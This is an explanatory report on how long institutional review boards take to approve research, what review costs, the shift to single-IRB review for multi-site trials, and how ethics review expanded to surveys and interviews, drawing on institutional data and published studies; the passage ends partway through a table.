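At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), every researcher fills in the same online form. UNC's *Review Process Overview* says the researcher's department must approve the form before the institutional review board (IRB) sees it. The IRB office then decides which type of review the study needs. Staff handle exempt and expedited studies as they arrive. Studies that involve more than minimal risk, or vulnerable people who need special protection, go to a full board meeting.

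Few studies go to the full board at a campus that does little medical research. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of applications were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board, according to its *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At Mount Sinai, the full board handled 150 of the 923 new studies that the hospital approved in-house in 2025, or 16%.

Even when the board doesn't need to meet, Ohio University's *IRB Review Levels* lists five to seven business days for staff to check that a submission is complete, five for the reviewer and one or two to process the result. A study that comes back for revisions starts another round, so the university advises researchers to allow at least two weeks for each round.

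Full-board studies also have to wait for a meeting. UNC normally needs the application two weeks before the meeting and sends comments up to a week after it. Researchers may therefore hear nothing for three weeks, even if the board needs only an hour to discuss the study.

### Changes before and after approval

Ethics boards usually ask for changes, and review takes longer when they do. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* covers 969 protocols that 25 committees approved in 1994. The committees approved 31% without changes, in a median of 16 days. The median was 27 days for protocols that needed minor changes and 48 days for those that needed major ones.

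Much of the extra time can come from waiting for researchers to reply to the committee. At a hospital committee in Mozambique, applications waited an average of 16 days for the meeting, 7 for comments and 3 for final approval after the investigator replied. Investigators took 36 days to reply, according to *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)*. More than 90% of the protocols there needed corrections or additional information.

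Review continues after a study is approved. UNC researchers need permission for any change to a study, including new staff or a reworded questionnaire. They must also renew their approval at least once a year unless the study is exempt. If approval lapses, they have to stop work until the board renews it, except for treatment that would be harmful to interrupt.

These later reviews make up most of a board's work. In 2025 Mount Sinai approved 4,249 modifications, more than four times the number of new studies and about 1.1 for each active study under local review. The mean wait was 15 days for expedited modifications and 50 for those that went to the full board, or about 17.5 days overall. At that rate, a three-year study would spend roughly 60 days waiting for modifications to be approved, about as long as many studies wait for their first approval. Little of that should be lost research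 time, since work usually continues under the old protocol.

### Turnaround times at four institutions

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports review times for the university's medical campus every quarter. UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, publishes a median for each month, so its row in the table gives the lowest and highest monthly medians. All figures are the median number of days from submission of a new study to the final decision.

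| Institution and period | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| UNC, 2025 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| UT Southwestern, December 2023 to December 2024 | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
| Mount Sinai, 2025 | not listed | 45 | 73 |

The Boston full-board figure comes from only nine studies, about a quarter of which took more than 41 days. All four institutions chose to publish their times, and slower institutions may be less willing to do so. The boards also review different mixes of studies, so the table can't show which is most efficient.

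The division of review time between the IRB and others varied as much as the total time. At UNC, the median full-board study spent 29 days with the IRB and 29 with the investigator. In Boston, the medians were 21 days with the IRB and 1 day with the investigator. At Mount Sinai, the IRB office had the file for a median of 40 days, and the study team, the sponsor and other offices had it for 33.

Review time is split similarly between committees and researchers abroad. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with researchers, with a range of 33 to 165 days. In the Netherlands, 443 studies that got decisions in mid-2019 took a median of 98 days, 50 of them with committees, according to *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*.

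Hunter argues that even the 77-day wait does little harm to science, because researchers work on other projects in the meantime. This is a good argument about the quantity of research, since researchers who fill the gaps complete about as many studies a year as they would without the wait. But each result still arrives 77 days later than it could have, which matters if patients or other scientists need it. The argument also applies less well to a doctoral student with one project than to a professor with six.

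By the formula for added time, UNC's waits lengthen a small study by a larger percentage than a big one. If researchers can use half of the wait for other necessary work, a 58-day wait makes a three-year trial take 2.6% longer, and a 12-day wait makes a three-month exempt survey take 6.7% longer.

### What makes review slow

*Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process*, published by Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, describes one project that looked for the causes of long reviews. The article lists several faults in applications, such as consent forms full of jargon, poor descriptions of data security, and vagueness about payment or how long the study would last. The boards were also at fault, because some of their letters were hard to understand and some reviewers raised problems on the second or third round that they had missed on the first.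 Delays from these late objections are hard to defend, since the researcher could have fixed everything at once.

*Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* reports that, at one academic medical institution, studies with a sponsor took a mean of 51 days to get approval, compared with 71 days for those without one. Sponsorship may help researchers avoid faults in their applications by paying for specialist staff to write them, but the two groups could differ in other ways.

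The best data on the boards themselves come from the five University of California campuses, where Caligiuri and colleagues found median approval times of 66 to 76 days, depending on the type of trial. Approval took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff were professionally certified. Three of the 15 committees took a median of 57 days for their part of the review, twice as long as the other 12.

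Reviews by other offices also affected approval times. A trial often needed a radiation safety check, a biosafety review or an analysis of which costs insurers would cover before the IRB could approve it. At two campuses, half of the trials needed three or more of these reviews, and the median approval time was 85 days. At the other three, 15% needed that many, and the median was 58 days.

Caligiuri and colleagues also report that the median fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, which they take as a sign that monthly feedback works. But they included only trials that campuses both received and approved in 2014. A trial submitted in September therefore counted only if it was approved within four months, while one submitted in January had almost a year. This rule probably explains some of the drop.

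Two reforms had small measured effects. When seven US sites sent protocols through a separate scientific review committee, the median time for ethics review rose from 24 to 30 days, not counting days with the investigator, according to *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research*. In Britain, some committees gained an ethics officer to try to reduce delays. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* compared them with other committees over the same months. The average time fell by 1.3 days in committees with an officer and rose by 0.3 days in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

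Faster IRB review might not make studies start earlier. According to Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials*, David Dilts studied how a cancer center at Vanderbilt University opened its trials, counted more than 110 steps, and concluded that the IRB was not the main cause of delay. He said halving the IRB's time would not open studies twice as fast.

### Staff time and fees

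Direct costs are harder to find than turnaround times. Linderkamp, Papazacharias and colleagues (2026), in *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies*, estimated that a German study of existing patient records takes 4 to 10 hours to prepare and submit, and 4.5 to 8.5 hours for the committee to process. At hospital doctors' pay, that comes to between €162 and €388. They got the hours by asking ChatGPT and Gemini and timed no real applications, so the estimates are little better than informed guesses.

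In the United States, universities pay for IRBs out of the overhead they charge on grants, so researchers never see a price. But many universities charge companies for review. The Institute for Progress compared the posted fees of 44 research universities with those of three independent boards, which don't belong to any single university. The fees were similar, except that the independent boards charged more for yearly renewals. One independent board quoted $1,105 for the rare-disease study that had waited 2.5 years. That is about 0.2% of the average yearly cost of a standard NIH research grant, $664,000. Fees may not match what review costs, but going by these numbers, the delay probably costs much more than the review.

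### What Silberman and Kahn concluded

Silberman and Kahn reviewed 52 studies and found that ethics review imposes a burden, but they could not estimate its size. The studies also showed that waiting for approval had delayed the start of some projects and that some boards had made decisions at odds with federal guidance. Silberman and Kahn thought the evidence was too limited to base reform on, and they said no national system existed to collect better evidence.

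Advocates have since used the paper to support stronger claims than it makes. The Institute for Progress calls it the field's largest meta-analysis and says the available data point to "substantial and uneven burdens". A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which Silberman and Kahn said they couldn't do with the evidence available. The paper supports "uneven", since boards gave different answers on identical protocols, but not "substantial". Its conclusion is an awkward basis for a proposal to rewrite federal rules.

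Since 2011, more institutions have published their turnaround times. These figures make it easier to estimate how long review takes, but they provide little evidence of how much of that time delayed the research or what participants gained from the review.

### University boards and independent boards

For its own evidence, the Institute for Progress compares review times at university and independent boards. Its university figures come from a single veterans' hospital between 2009 and 2011, and it calls them representative based on informal conversations with academics. The independent figures in its chart come from BRANY, a board that four New York medical centers founded in 1998.

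The veterans' hospital took a median of 131 days to approve a full-board study, 85 to approve an expedited one and 82 to approve an exempt one. Investigators' slow replies caused 80% of the extreme delays there. Veterans' hospitals also seem to be slow as a group, since ten of their largest boards averaged 112 days. Full-board medians of 58 days at UNC and 22 at Boston University suggest that 131 days is a poor guide to universities today.

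The independent boards' figures measure the time to a first decision, whereas the hospital's run from first submission to final approval and include the researchers' time. In *IRB Services*, BRANY promises to review complete submissions within seven days and to report the board's decision a day or two after the meeting. Advarra's *Reliable IRB Reviews* gives four to five business days for a full-board review, though follow-up questions can add to this. WCG gives five to eight days. In *IRB Target Turnaround Times*, Emory University also cautions researchers that its own board's time to a first decision is not the time to approval.

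A fairer comparison counts only the days that a university's IRB held the file. For full-board studies, the medians were 21 days at Boston University, 29 at UNC and 40 at Mount Sinai, against about nine at BRANY. The gap is about two to four weeks, versus four months in the Institute for Progress's comparison. Even that may be too large, because the universities' days include later rounds of review and BRANY's don't. The gap almost disappears for minimal-risk studies. BRANY promises a decision on these within seven days, and the Boston medians were five and seven.

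Independent boards are probably faster for full-board studies, if only because BRANY meets twice a week. But a university researcher might not get the full benefit, because the university's own office still has to agree to rely on the outside board. At Mount Sinai, that agreement took a median of 34 days in 2025 and the whole process took 82, longer than the hospital's own full-board review. In early 2026 the whole process took 98 days, according to Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarterly Dashboard Q1 2026* (2026). UT Southwestern handled requests to rely on an outside board faster, with monthly medians of 9 to 45 days. Some outside boards belong to other universities, and the studies sent to outside boards may be more complex.

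The Institute for Progress proposes making reliance automatic, which could remove most of the 34 days at Mount Sinai, depending on what the office does in that time. If the office is waiting for a biosafety or radiation check that the study needs anyway, changing the ethics board won't make the study start sooner.

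## Repeated review at many sites and the move to a single board

A trial that enrolled patients at 20 US hospitals used to need approval from up to 20 ethics boards, all reviewing the same protocol. Silberman and Kahn thought this duplication was the only burden with evidence good enough to guide reform. Federal agencies now require a single board for most of the multi-site research they fund, but many hospitals have kept parts of their own review.

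### Why every hospital reviewed the same protocol

Federal rules didn't require each site to repeat the review. The FDA's regulation on studies at several institutions, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, lets the institutions share a review or rely on another qualified board. But each institution was responsible for research on its own patients, and probably saw risk and no benefit in relying on an outside board. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* describes how thousands of local IRBs developed over 40 years. In 2006 the FDA issued guidance that encouraged central review, but local boards still varied in their willingness to defer to a central board.

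Drug companies moved to a single board faster. According to the Institute for Progress, independent boards reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, though no rule required companies to use them.

### The last approval

Suppose a trial needs approval from 20 boards, and each has an 80% chance of finishing within 60 days. If their times are independent, the chance that all 20 finish within 60 days is

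$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1%. Each board would have to finish on time almost 97% of the time to give the trial an even chance. Real boards aren't fully independent, since a confusing protocol slows all of them down, so the true chance is probably higher than 1%. It is still far below 80%.

How much one slow board delays a trial depends on whether the sites have to start together. In a trial that assigns whole hospitals to one treatment or another, the team may need approval at every hospital before it can begin, in which case the slowest board determines the start date. Many other trials let each hospital enroll patients as soon as it has approval, so the average wait matters more than the longest one. If 20 sites enroll at the same rate and one starts 100 days late, the trial reaches its enrollment target only about five days later.

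### Identical protocols, different answers

The best-known study of duplicate review comes from US veterans' hospitals. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Lee Green and colleagues (2006) tracked the process of seeking approval for one observational study at 43 sites. Their staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the IRB process alone, or 109 hours per site. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

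One site exempted the study from review and another refused it as too risky. Either the study was dangerous and the other sites failed to protect their patients, or it was harmless and the refusal protected nobody. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for any change to the study's procedures or substance. Most requests concerned the wording of the consent form.

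*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* found the same focus on consent forms when researchers sent two protocols to many boards. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, with a range of 0 to 139. Some boards accepted an earlier board's decision. The researchers applied first at the coordinating site and then sent its approval to the other sites, which they thought reduced the number of changes.

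Duplicate review isn't always slow. Patel and colleagues studied 14 boards, which took about 14 days on average, with little variation. They attribute this to the nature of the project and the ready-made materials each site received. Sites took another 30 days after approval to start work, so a single board could have saved at most a small part of the time.

Other local offices can cause more delay than the IRB. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a study at 48 veterans' facilities. The median time to get a facility's approval fell from 255 days in the first phase of recruitment to 94 in the second, mainly because the team hired an experienced IRB specialist. The hospitals' research and development committees took most of the time, and the IRBs added only two to four weeks. But many of those committees required much the same documents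 as the IRB, so the specialist's work helped with both.

None of these studies measured whether repeated review made participants safer. When a board made the consent form clearer at one hospital, patients there benefited but patients at the others did not. Jerry Menikoff, who headed the federal office that oversees human-subjects research, argued in 2010 that multiple reviews could even reduce protection, because each board might assume that another had caught the problem. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites some findings in support of that concern. His argument is plausible, but a second board can also catch a problem that the first one missed.

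### The 2018 mandate and reliance agreements

As NIH director, Francis Collins wrote in *NIH New Policy Single IRB for Multi-site Studies* (2016) that duplicate review "adds time, but generally does not meaningfully enhance protections". From January 25, 2018, NIH required a single IRB for most studies it funds in which several US sites follow the same protocol.

From January 2020, the revised Common Rule added a similar requirement for cooperative research, meaning research that involves more than one institution. eCFR's *Cooperative Research* requires US institutions to rely on a single IRB for the part of the research done in the United States. This requirement may apply where the NIH policy may not, such as when one hospital only scans the participants and another only analyzes their samples.

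Institutions carry out the policy through reliance agreements, contracts in which one institution accepts the decisions of another's board. Lawyers could take months to negotiate a new contract for each study, so NIH funded SMART IRB, a standard agreement that an institution signs once. More than 1,080 institutions and other bodies had signed it by March 2023 (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023, *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*; this is Jonathan Green of NIH, not the Green of the veterans' study). For each study, the sites "cede" review to the chosen board and send it any relevant local information.

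In the example above, a trial has an 80% chance of approval within 60 days with a single board, compared with about 1% with 20 boards. But if the single board is slow, every site has to wait. Under the old system, the fastest hospitals could start while the others were still reviewing. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial that waited 11 months for its first institution to get approval under a reliance arrangement, while later ones took about one month each.

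Each site must also agree to rely on the single board's review, which adds another set of waits. If 20 sites each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing within a month, the chance that they all do is about 1%. Mount Sinai's median of 34 days to agree to rely on an outside board suggests that this step can take as long as some ethics reviews.

### The INVESTED vaccine trial

The most widely cited test of the new system took place within INVESTED, a trial that compared two flu vaccine formulations in people with heart disease. Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*, surveyed sites that agreed to try SMART IRB in the trial's first year. These are the mean times they report:

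| | 13 sites that ceded review | One site that did not | Published averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to IRB approval | 81 | 121 | 103 |
| Days to first enrollment | 126 | 149 | 169 |

The sites that ceded review got approval 40 days sooner, but the comparison rests on a single hospital, where one slow coordinator could have caused the whole difference. The 22-day advantage over the published average depends less on one site, but the published figures come from other studies, which may have been more complicated. Vardeny and colleagues acknowledge the small number of sites and the lack of a control group.

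The second row matters more for measuring delay. By the first enrollment, the ceding sites' 40-day advantage had shrunk to 23 days, because they took 45 days from approval to their first participant, compared with 28 at the other site. They may have been waiting for something else, such as a contract or a vaccine shipment, in which case part of the time saved in review did not make enrollment start sooner. With only one comparison site, the difference could also be chance.

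Ceding review also cost more than the estimate for local review, though there were no established baseline figures for comparison. Only 47% of the people surveyed were satisfied or very satisfied. The Institute for Progress attributes the extra cost and work to sites' unfamiliarity with the process, and Vardeny and colleagues also expected a learning curve. If they were right, later trials should have been cheaper, but no one seems to have repeated the comparison.

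### How local review came back

The mandate left each institution responsible for the safety of its own participants. A hospital still has to know what research is done on its wards, whether the investigators are competent and whether its pharmacy can support the work. It also has to tell the outside board about "local context", such as state laws, usual medical practice and the people likely to enroll.

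Some of this information helps protect research participants. An outside board might describe a treatment as standard care when the hospital doesn't use it, or approve a consent procedure that breaks state law. But the easiest way for a hospital to collect the information is to ask researchers for a full application, often through the same software it uses for its own IRB. Green, Goodman and colleagues summarize a half-day workshop in March 2022, where attendees from 47 organizations reported that most relying institutions still required an internal submission. Some institutions checked only a few details, while others repeated the entire regulatory review without calling it that.

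Researchers may have to fill in two applications, one for the outside board and one for their own hospital. The lead team also has to pass questions between the board and every site, which local IRB offices used to do. A team that runs one such study every few years gets too little practice to become good at this work. Workshop participants suggested that institutions hire specialists to do it, which is consistent with the large improvement at the 48 veterans' facilities.

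*Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* describes how these steps delayed one study. The University of Pittsburgh's board reviewed the study for all the participating institutions, but some did their own detailed review before ceding oversight to it. One required a change after it had ceded, which delayed recruitment there by seven weeks. Approval from the single board took longer than expected, and the team postponed the start of the study by two months. The institutions made fewer errors in their forms after Pittsburgh began sending the forms out partly completed.

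The mandate may slow minimal-risk studies. Participants in the 2022 workshop argued that most local boards approve such studies in under two weeks, so coordinating a single review can take more effort than it saves. That depends on the institution. Expedited review takes a median of five days at Boston University but 45 at Mount Sinai, where a researcher might find the extra coordination worthwhile.

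### Evaluations since 2024

Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024), in *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, asked 21 experts what local review is for. In the second round, 10 of the remaining 20 ranked compliance with laws and policies as the most important goal, and 9 chose protecting local participants. The choice of goal affects how much review a hospital needs to do. A lawyer could write down a state's requirements once for use in every study, but a judgment about a particular group of patients may have to be made again each time.

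Sixteen of the 20 experts thought the current process adequately considered state and local laws, but only 9 thought it adequately considered the characteristics of participants. They agreed that some studies should be exempt from the single-board requirement, but not on which ones. Of the 13 types they considered, only non-clinical studies whose sites do different things got majority support for an exemption.

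Morain and colleagues conclude from the few earlier evaluations that single boards may save time, though perhaps less than expected, and that their effect on participants is less clear. NIH paid for a plan to evaluate its policy, but the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019) came out almost 20 months after the mandate took effect, too late to collect comparable data on the old system in real time. No national before-and-after study seems to have followed.

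This gap allows for both sides of the 2026 dispute between Pearce and Tsan. Tsan argued that the mandate had eliminated delays from multiple boards. Pearce replied that later studies found that the work had often shifted or even increased, and cited a median of 216 days between a trial's kickoff call and approval by its central board. The studies undermine Tsan's claim, but the 216 days are weaker evidence because they appear to come from a trauma trial that enrolled patients who couldn't give consent. Such trials must first consult the local community, which takes time however many boards there are.

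Networks may benefit more from single-board review when they use the same board for every trial. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (2026) describes the board that serves NIH StrokeNet, a group of hospitals that run stroke trials together. One liaison handles all submissions, and the chair works with investigators while they are still writing the protocol, so they can fix problems before formal review. The board may still be slower than independent ones, but its hospitals learn only one set of procedures, whereas a hospital in many unrelated trials has to learn a new set for each outside board.

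### The FDA's unfinished rule

The federal mandates don't cover company trials that take no federal money. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed to require a single board for the US part of most multi-site studies it regulates. The comment period closed that November, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*. By August 2026, the FDA did not appear to have issued a final rule. The existing rule, as of February 2026, allowed shared review but didn't require it.

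The government revived the plan to require a single board in 2026. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), which aims to keep early drug trials in the United States, estimates that IRB approval and contracts can add up to 13 months. Ropes & Gray's legal summary, *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), lists the requirement only as a "potential rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking can take more than a year, though the FDA could save time by building on its 2022 proposal.

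The government's agenda includes a separate HHS proposal on research exemptions and IRB oversight, according to the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities.

An FDA mandate would probably save much less than 13 months. Companies would still have to negotiate a contract with each hospital, and many already use an independent board. Trials at hospitals that still insist on their own full review would save the most time, provided those hospitals don't repeat that review when they check local context.

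## How ethics review spread to social science and minimal-risk studies

Federal officials set up ethics boards to control risky medical experiments. By the 1990s the same boards were also reviewing surveys, interviews and oral history, a spread that critics call mission creep. Congress never clearly asked for this expansion, which came mostly from small changes in the wording of the rules and from universities' own choices.

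### A definition written for doctors

The first federal requirement, in 1966, concerned medical research paid for by the Public Health Service, the parent agency of NIH. Dael Wolfle, who had helped write the recommendation behind it, later said that he and his colleagues had never meant it to cover surveys and questionnaires. NIH's director, James Shannon, thought that behavioral scientists who asked insecure people about their sex lives caused more trouble than doctors who used needles. In December 1966 the service extended the policy to the social sciences, although sociologists had warned that local committees might be incompetent or biased. Schrag (2009) reconstructed this history from government archives in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*.

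The current definitions of research and human subjects go back to a commission that Congress created after the Tuskegee scandal. The commission introduced the test of "generalizable knowledge" to separate medical research from ordinary treatment, and the test works well for distinguishing an experimental drug from a routine prescription. But the commission also counted anyone a researcher interacted with as a human subject, so its rules covered every scholar who interviewed living people. Its own staff sociologist pointed out that the commissioners were recommending rules for educational research without having examined it in detail.

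Officials could see that review had spread too far, and in 1981 HHS exempted most surveys and interviews. A survey needed review only if it recorded who the respondents were, asked about sensitive behavior such as drug use, and also collected answers that could get respondents into legal or financial trouble. The rules applied only to research that HHS paid for. Schrag thinks probably only a handful of social science projects a year still needed review.

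The exemption soon lost most of its effect. Within months HHS was sending universities model "assurances", the written promises institutions make in return for federal research money. In these models, HHS encouraged universities to apply the federal rules to all their research, whoever funded it. Edward Pattullo, who had chaired Harvard's ethics board, estimated that most had signed one by 1985. The 1991 Common Rule then dropped the condition about sensitive behavior and added damage to "reputation" to the list of harms. An interview about a quarrel at work could then need review if the researcher recorded the speaker's name.

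In 1995 the federal office in charge advised that researchers should not decide for themselves whether a study was exempt. In 1979 the department's lawyers had wanted to let researchers decide, because checking every exemption might take as much effort as the review that exemptions were supposed to replace. According to Schrag, the office gave no evidence that researchers often got exemptions wrong.

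Universities could refuse to extend the federal rules to unfunded work. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of at least 174 institutions that had done so by 2006. But a university can still review unfunded work under its own policies. Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers, complains that its review board regularly tells him to stop unfunded social science studies so that they don't enroll more people than planned.

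Ethics review spread in a similar way in other countries, where critics call it "ethics creep". Grohmann (2025) points out in *EthicAlly* that journals and funders now often demand proof of ethics review in every field. Austrian law requires it only for biomedical research, so some Austrian social scientists have no committee to apply to. This makes it harder for them to publish in leading journals or join international projects.

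### The shutdowns of 1998–2002

Until the late 1990s, university ethics boards relied on faculty volunteers, and federal officials had little money or authority to check on the boards. That changed after several scandals, including the death of Nicole Wan, who received a lethal dose of an anesthetic in a 1996 University of Rochester study. According to the Institute for Progress, HHS halted or limited federally funded work at eight leading institutions, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, from 1998 to 2002.

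Some of these actions followed harm to participants. Regulators suspended research at Hopkins, for example, weeks after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. But the Institute for Progress reports that federal inspectors focused largely on procedure, such as whether boards had documented every step.

Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* describes a case from around 2000. A geneticist sent a family-history questionnaire to people who had agreed to take part in a study, and one participant's father complained that he had never consented to the use of his own information. The government stopped that study and more than a thousand others, some with little or no connection to genetics, and all of them had to go through another review before resuming.

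Greg Koski, who became director of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) in 2000, wrote that the suspensions had created a "climate of fear" and that the resulting caution often impeded research without better protecting participants. Koski ran the agency that enforces the federal rules, so he had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

After the shutdowns, boards had much more to fear from approving too much than from approving too little. If a board let through a study that hurt someone, or failed to document a decision, the whole university could lose its funding. If it blocked a harmless study, it faced no federal penalty. (In 1966 the Surgeon General had promised to raise concerns with institutions that stopped harmless research, but only by writing to them.)

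As a rough illustration, suppose a university sends 500 harmless studies a year through extra review that delays each by 20 days, a loss of 10,000 study-days. A shutdown that stops 1,000 studies for 60 days loses 60,000. The extra review is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of a shutdown by at least 17 percentage points. The actual chance was much lower, since eight shutdowns in five years come to less than 1% a year for each institution even if only 200 were at risk. But administrators are held responsible for a shutdown, while researchers bear the 20-day delays. Extra review can therefore make sense to the administration even when it loses the university more research time than it saves.

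Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. In *Regulating Human Research*, as summarized by the Institute for Progress, the sociologist Sarah Babb argues that boards shifted from protecting participants towards protecting their institutions from penalties. In her account, compliance offices grew and documentation crowded out ethical discussion as staff did what inspectors rewarded. This would help explain why most of the changes that boards requested in the 43-site veterans' study concerned the wording of consent forms. But professional staff don't necessarily slow review. At the University of California, approval was faster where more of the staff had professional certification.

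### The infection checklist

The definition of research also causes trouble for hospitals that try to improve their care. A hospital that adopts a better hand-washing routine is just treating patients, but if it also records the results so other hospitals can learn from them, it may be doing research.

Peter Pronovost, an anesthesiologist at Johns Hopkins, designed a checklist of proven precautions against bloodstream infections from catheters, such as washing hands and removing catheters patients no longer needed. More than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan adopted it, and their average infection rate fell by 66%, as O'Reilly (2008) reported. Pronovost had submitted the project to the Hopkins board, which decided it was quality improvement and didn't need review.

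After the results appeared in a medical journal in December 2006, a single complaint started a federal investigation, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008). In July 2007 OHRP (2007) told Hopkins it had broken the rules. That fall OHRP ordered the Michigan hospitals to stop collecting data until each had ethics board approval, and told Hopkins to audit its other quality-improvement work.

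OHRP's order covered the collection of data, so patients in Michigan could still benefit from the precautions, though many people remember it as a ban on the checklist. The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in the *New York Times* that Hopkins had to halt the program in Michigan and its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* reports that OHRP disputed having stopped hospitals from using the checklist. The order did hold up research. *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* reports that, according to Pronovost, a follow-up study of whether the drop in infections had lasted was on hold.

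OHRP closed the case in February 2008, 100 days after its letters of November 6. By then the checklist had become standard care in Michigan, and the hospitals were sending Hopkins only data that didn't identify patients. OHRP (2008) concluded that the hospitals could continue without falling under the human-subjects rules. It also said that similar projects could probably get expedited review and permission to skip individual consent, American Medical News (2008) reported.

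If so, a correct decision at the start might have delayed the project by a few weeks at each hospital. The Hopkins board got into trouble for requiring too little review, which gave other boards a reason to treat borderline projects as research. Hospitals could also avoid the question by not measuring their results, which Pronovost warned OHRP was in effect encouraging.

### How much low-risk research gets extra review

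There seems to be no national count of low-risk studies that get a fuller review than the rules require. The closest evidence comes from the 43-site veterans' study, in which 31 sites sent the same project to the full board and ten used the quicker expedited procedure. If expedited review was enough, about three-quarters of the sites were too strict. But one project isn't enough to estimate a national rate, and veterans' hospitals may be unusually cautious.

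Researchers are responsible for some of the extra review. An administrator at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told Young that, even before the exemptions widened, boards received studies for expedited review that could have been exempt (*Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, 2019). Researchers who aren't sure which category applies have good reason to choose the safer one.

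Boards can also ask for more information than they need. One institution cut its application form from 25 pages to four, according to *Balancing act*. Unless its reviews got much worse, most of the old form was probably unnecessary.

The American Association of University Professors describes an observational study of substance abuse treatment that needed approval from nine boards. Getting the approvals took nearly 18 months and 17% of the research budget, partly because the other eight boards had to review every change that one board demanded. The researchers claimed that the reviews did not substantially change the study. They were not neutral, but their account is consistent with the veterans' study. The single-board rule should now prevent most such cases in federally funded research.

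### Whether surveys and interviews can harm people

Schrag mainly objects that officials regulated social science without evidence that it hurt anyone. In a 1976 survey for the national commission, only four of 729 behavioral projects reported harmful effects. Of 2,039 projects of all kinds, three reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed someone. These figures leave out harms that nobody noticed or admitted, but they suggest that serious harm was rare.

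A University of Illinois group argued in a white paper that mission creep by review boards threatened academic freedom and restricted research, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*. An AAUP report concluded that boards too often judge social science by the standards of clinical research.

Health officials defended review mainly as a protection for privacy. In 1979 Gerald Klerman, who ran the federal mental health agency, warned that a leak about someone's mental illness or childhood behavior could stigmatize them for life. He also said that expert reviewers had found poor safeguards in some proposals. Charles McCarthy, the official in charge of the human-subjects rules, argued that there were few documented abuses because review was working.

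McCarthy's argument is easier to test because many studies had not gone through review. The department had conducted most of its own surveys without ethics review, and its officials found no evidence of harm. When officials narrowed the 1981 exemptions ten years later, they did not cite a surge in abuses.

Interviews can endanger the people interviewed. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, subpoenaed interviews that former Northern Irish paramilitaries had given to a Boston College oral history project on a promise of confidentiality. Courts made the college hand over some of the recordings. An ethics board at MIT had stopped a political scientist in 1975 from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because it worried about the same kind of risk.

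Online experiments can affect many more people at once. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some of its users fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to test whether moods spread. The experiment involved 689,003 people, and the company had not asked them for specific consent. When the results came out in 2014, there was a public outcry. The measured effect was tiny: people who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. But an average that small can't show whether the experiment hurt a few users who were already depressed. (A 2025 study that tested AI-written arguments on unwitting Reddit users drew similar objections.)

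Whether a study needed review depended more on who ran it than on what it did to people. Cornell University researchers coauthored the Facebook study, but Cornell's board decided that it didn't need to review the project because the company had run the experiment. A Cornell student who wanted to interview a dozen adults might well have needed the board's permission.

Pattullo's 1979 proposal would have handled these cases better. He wanted to exempt research on competent adults from prior review unless it involved deceit, physical intrusion or withholding something that people needed or were used to having. By that test, the Facebook experiment would arguably have needed review, while most interviews would not. Pattullo accepted that conversations can hurt people but thought a free society had to tolerate the risk, a view the Boston College participants might not have shared.

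### The revised rules since 2019

The government started revising the Common Rule in 2011, and the main changes took effect on January 21, 2019. Surveys and interviews that record names and sensitive answers can now be exempt if a reviewer confirms that the privacy protections are adequate, as Young explains. The revised rule also excludes much oral history, journalism and biography from the definition of research. Studies no longer need yearly renewal if they were approved through the expedited procedure or have only data analysis left.

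In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill*, Schrag objected that the revised rule is still written to cover social science, which he believes the health department has no legal authority to regulate.

The best evidence on the effects comes from the veterans' hospitals, which audit their own research every year. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, compared their records from 2016 to 2024. The table adds 2018, the last full year before the change:

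| Measure | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt studies, share of all active studies | 6.1% | 6.2% | 21.9% |
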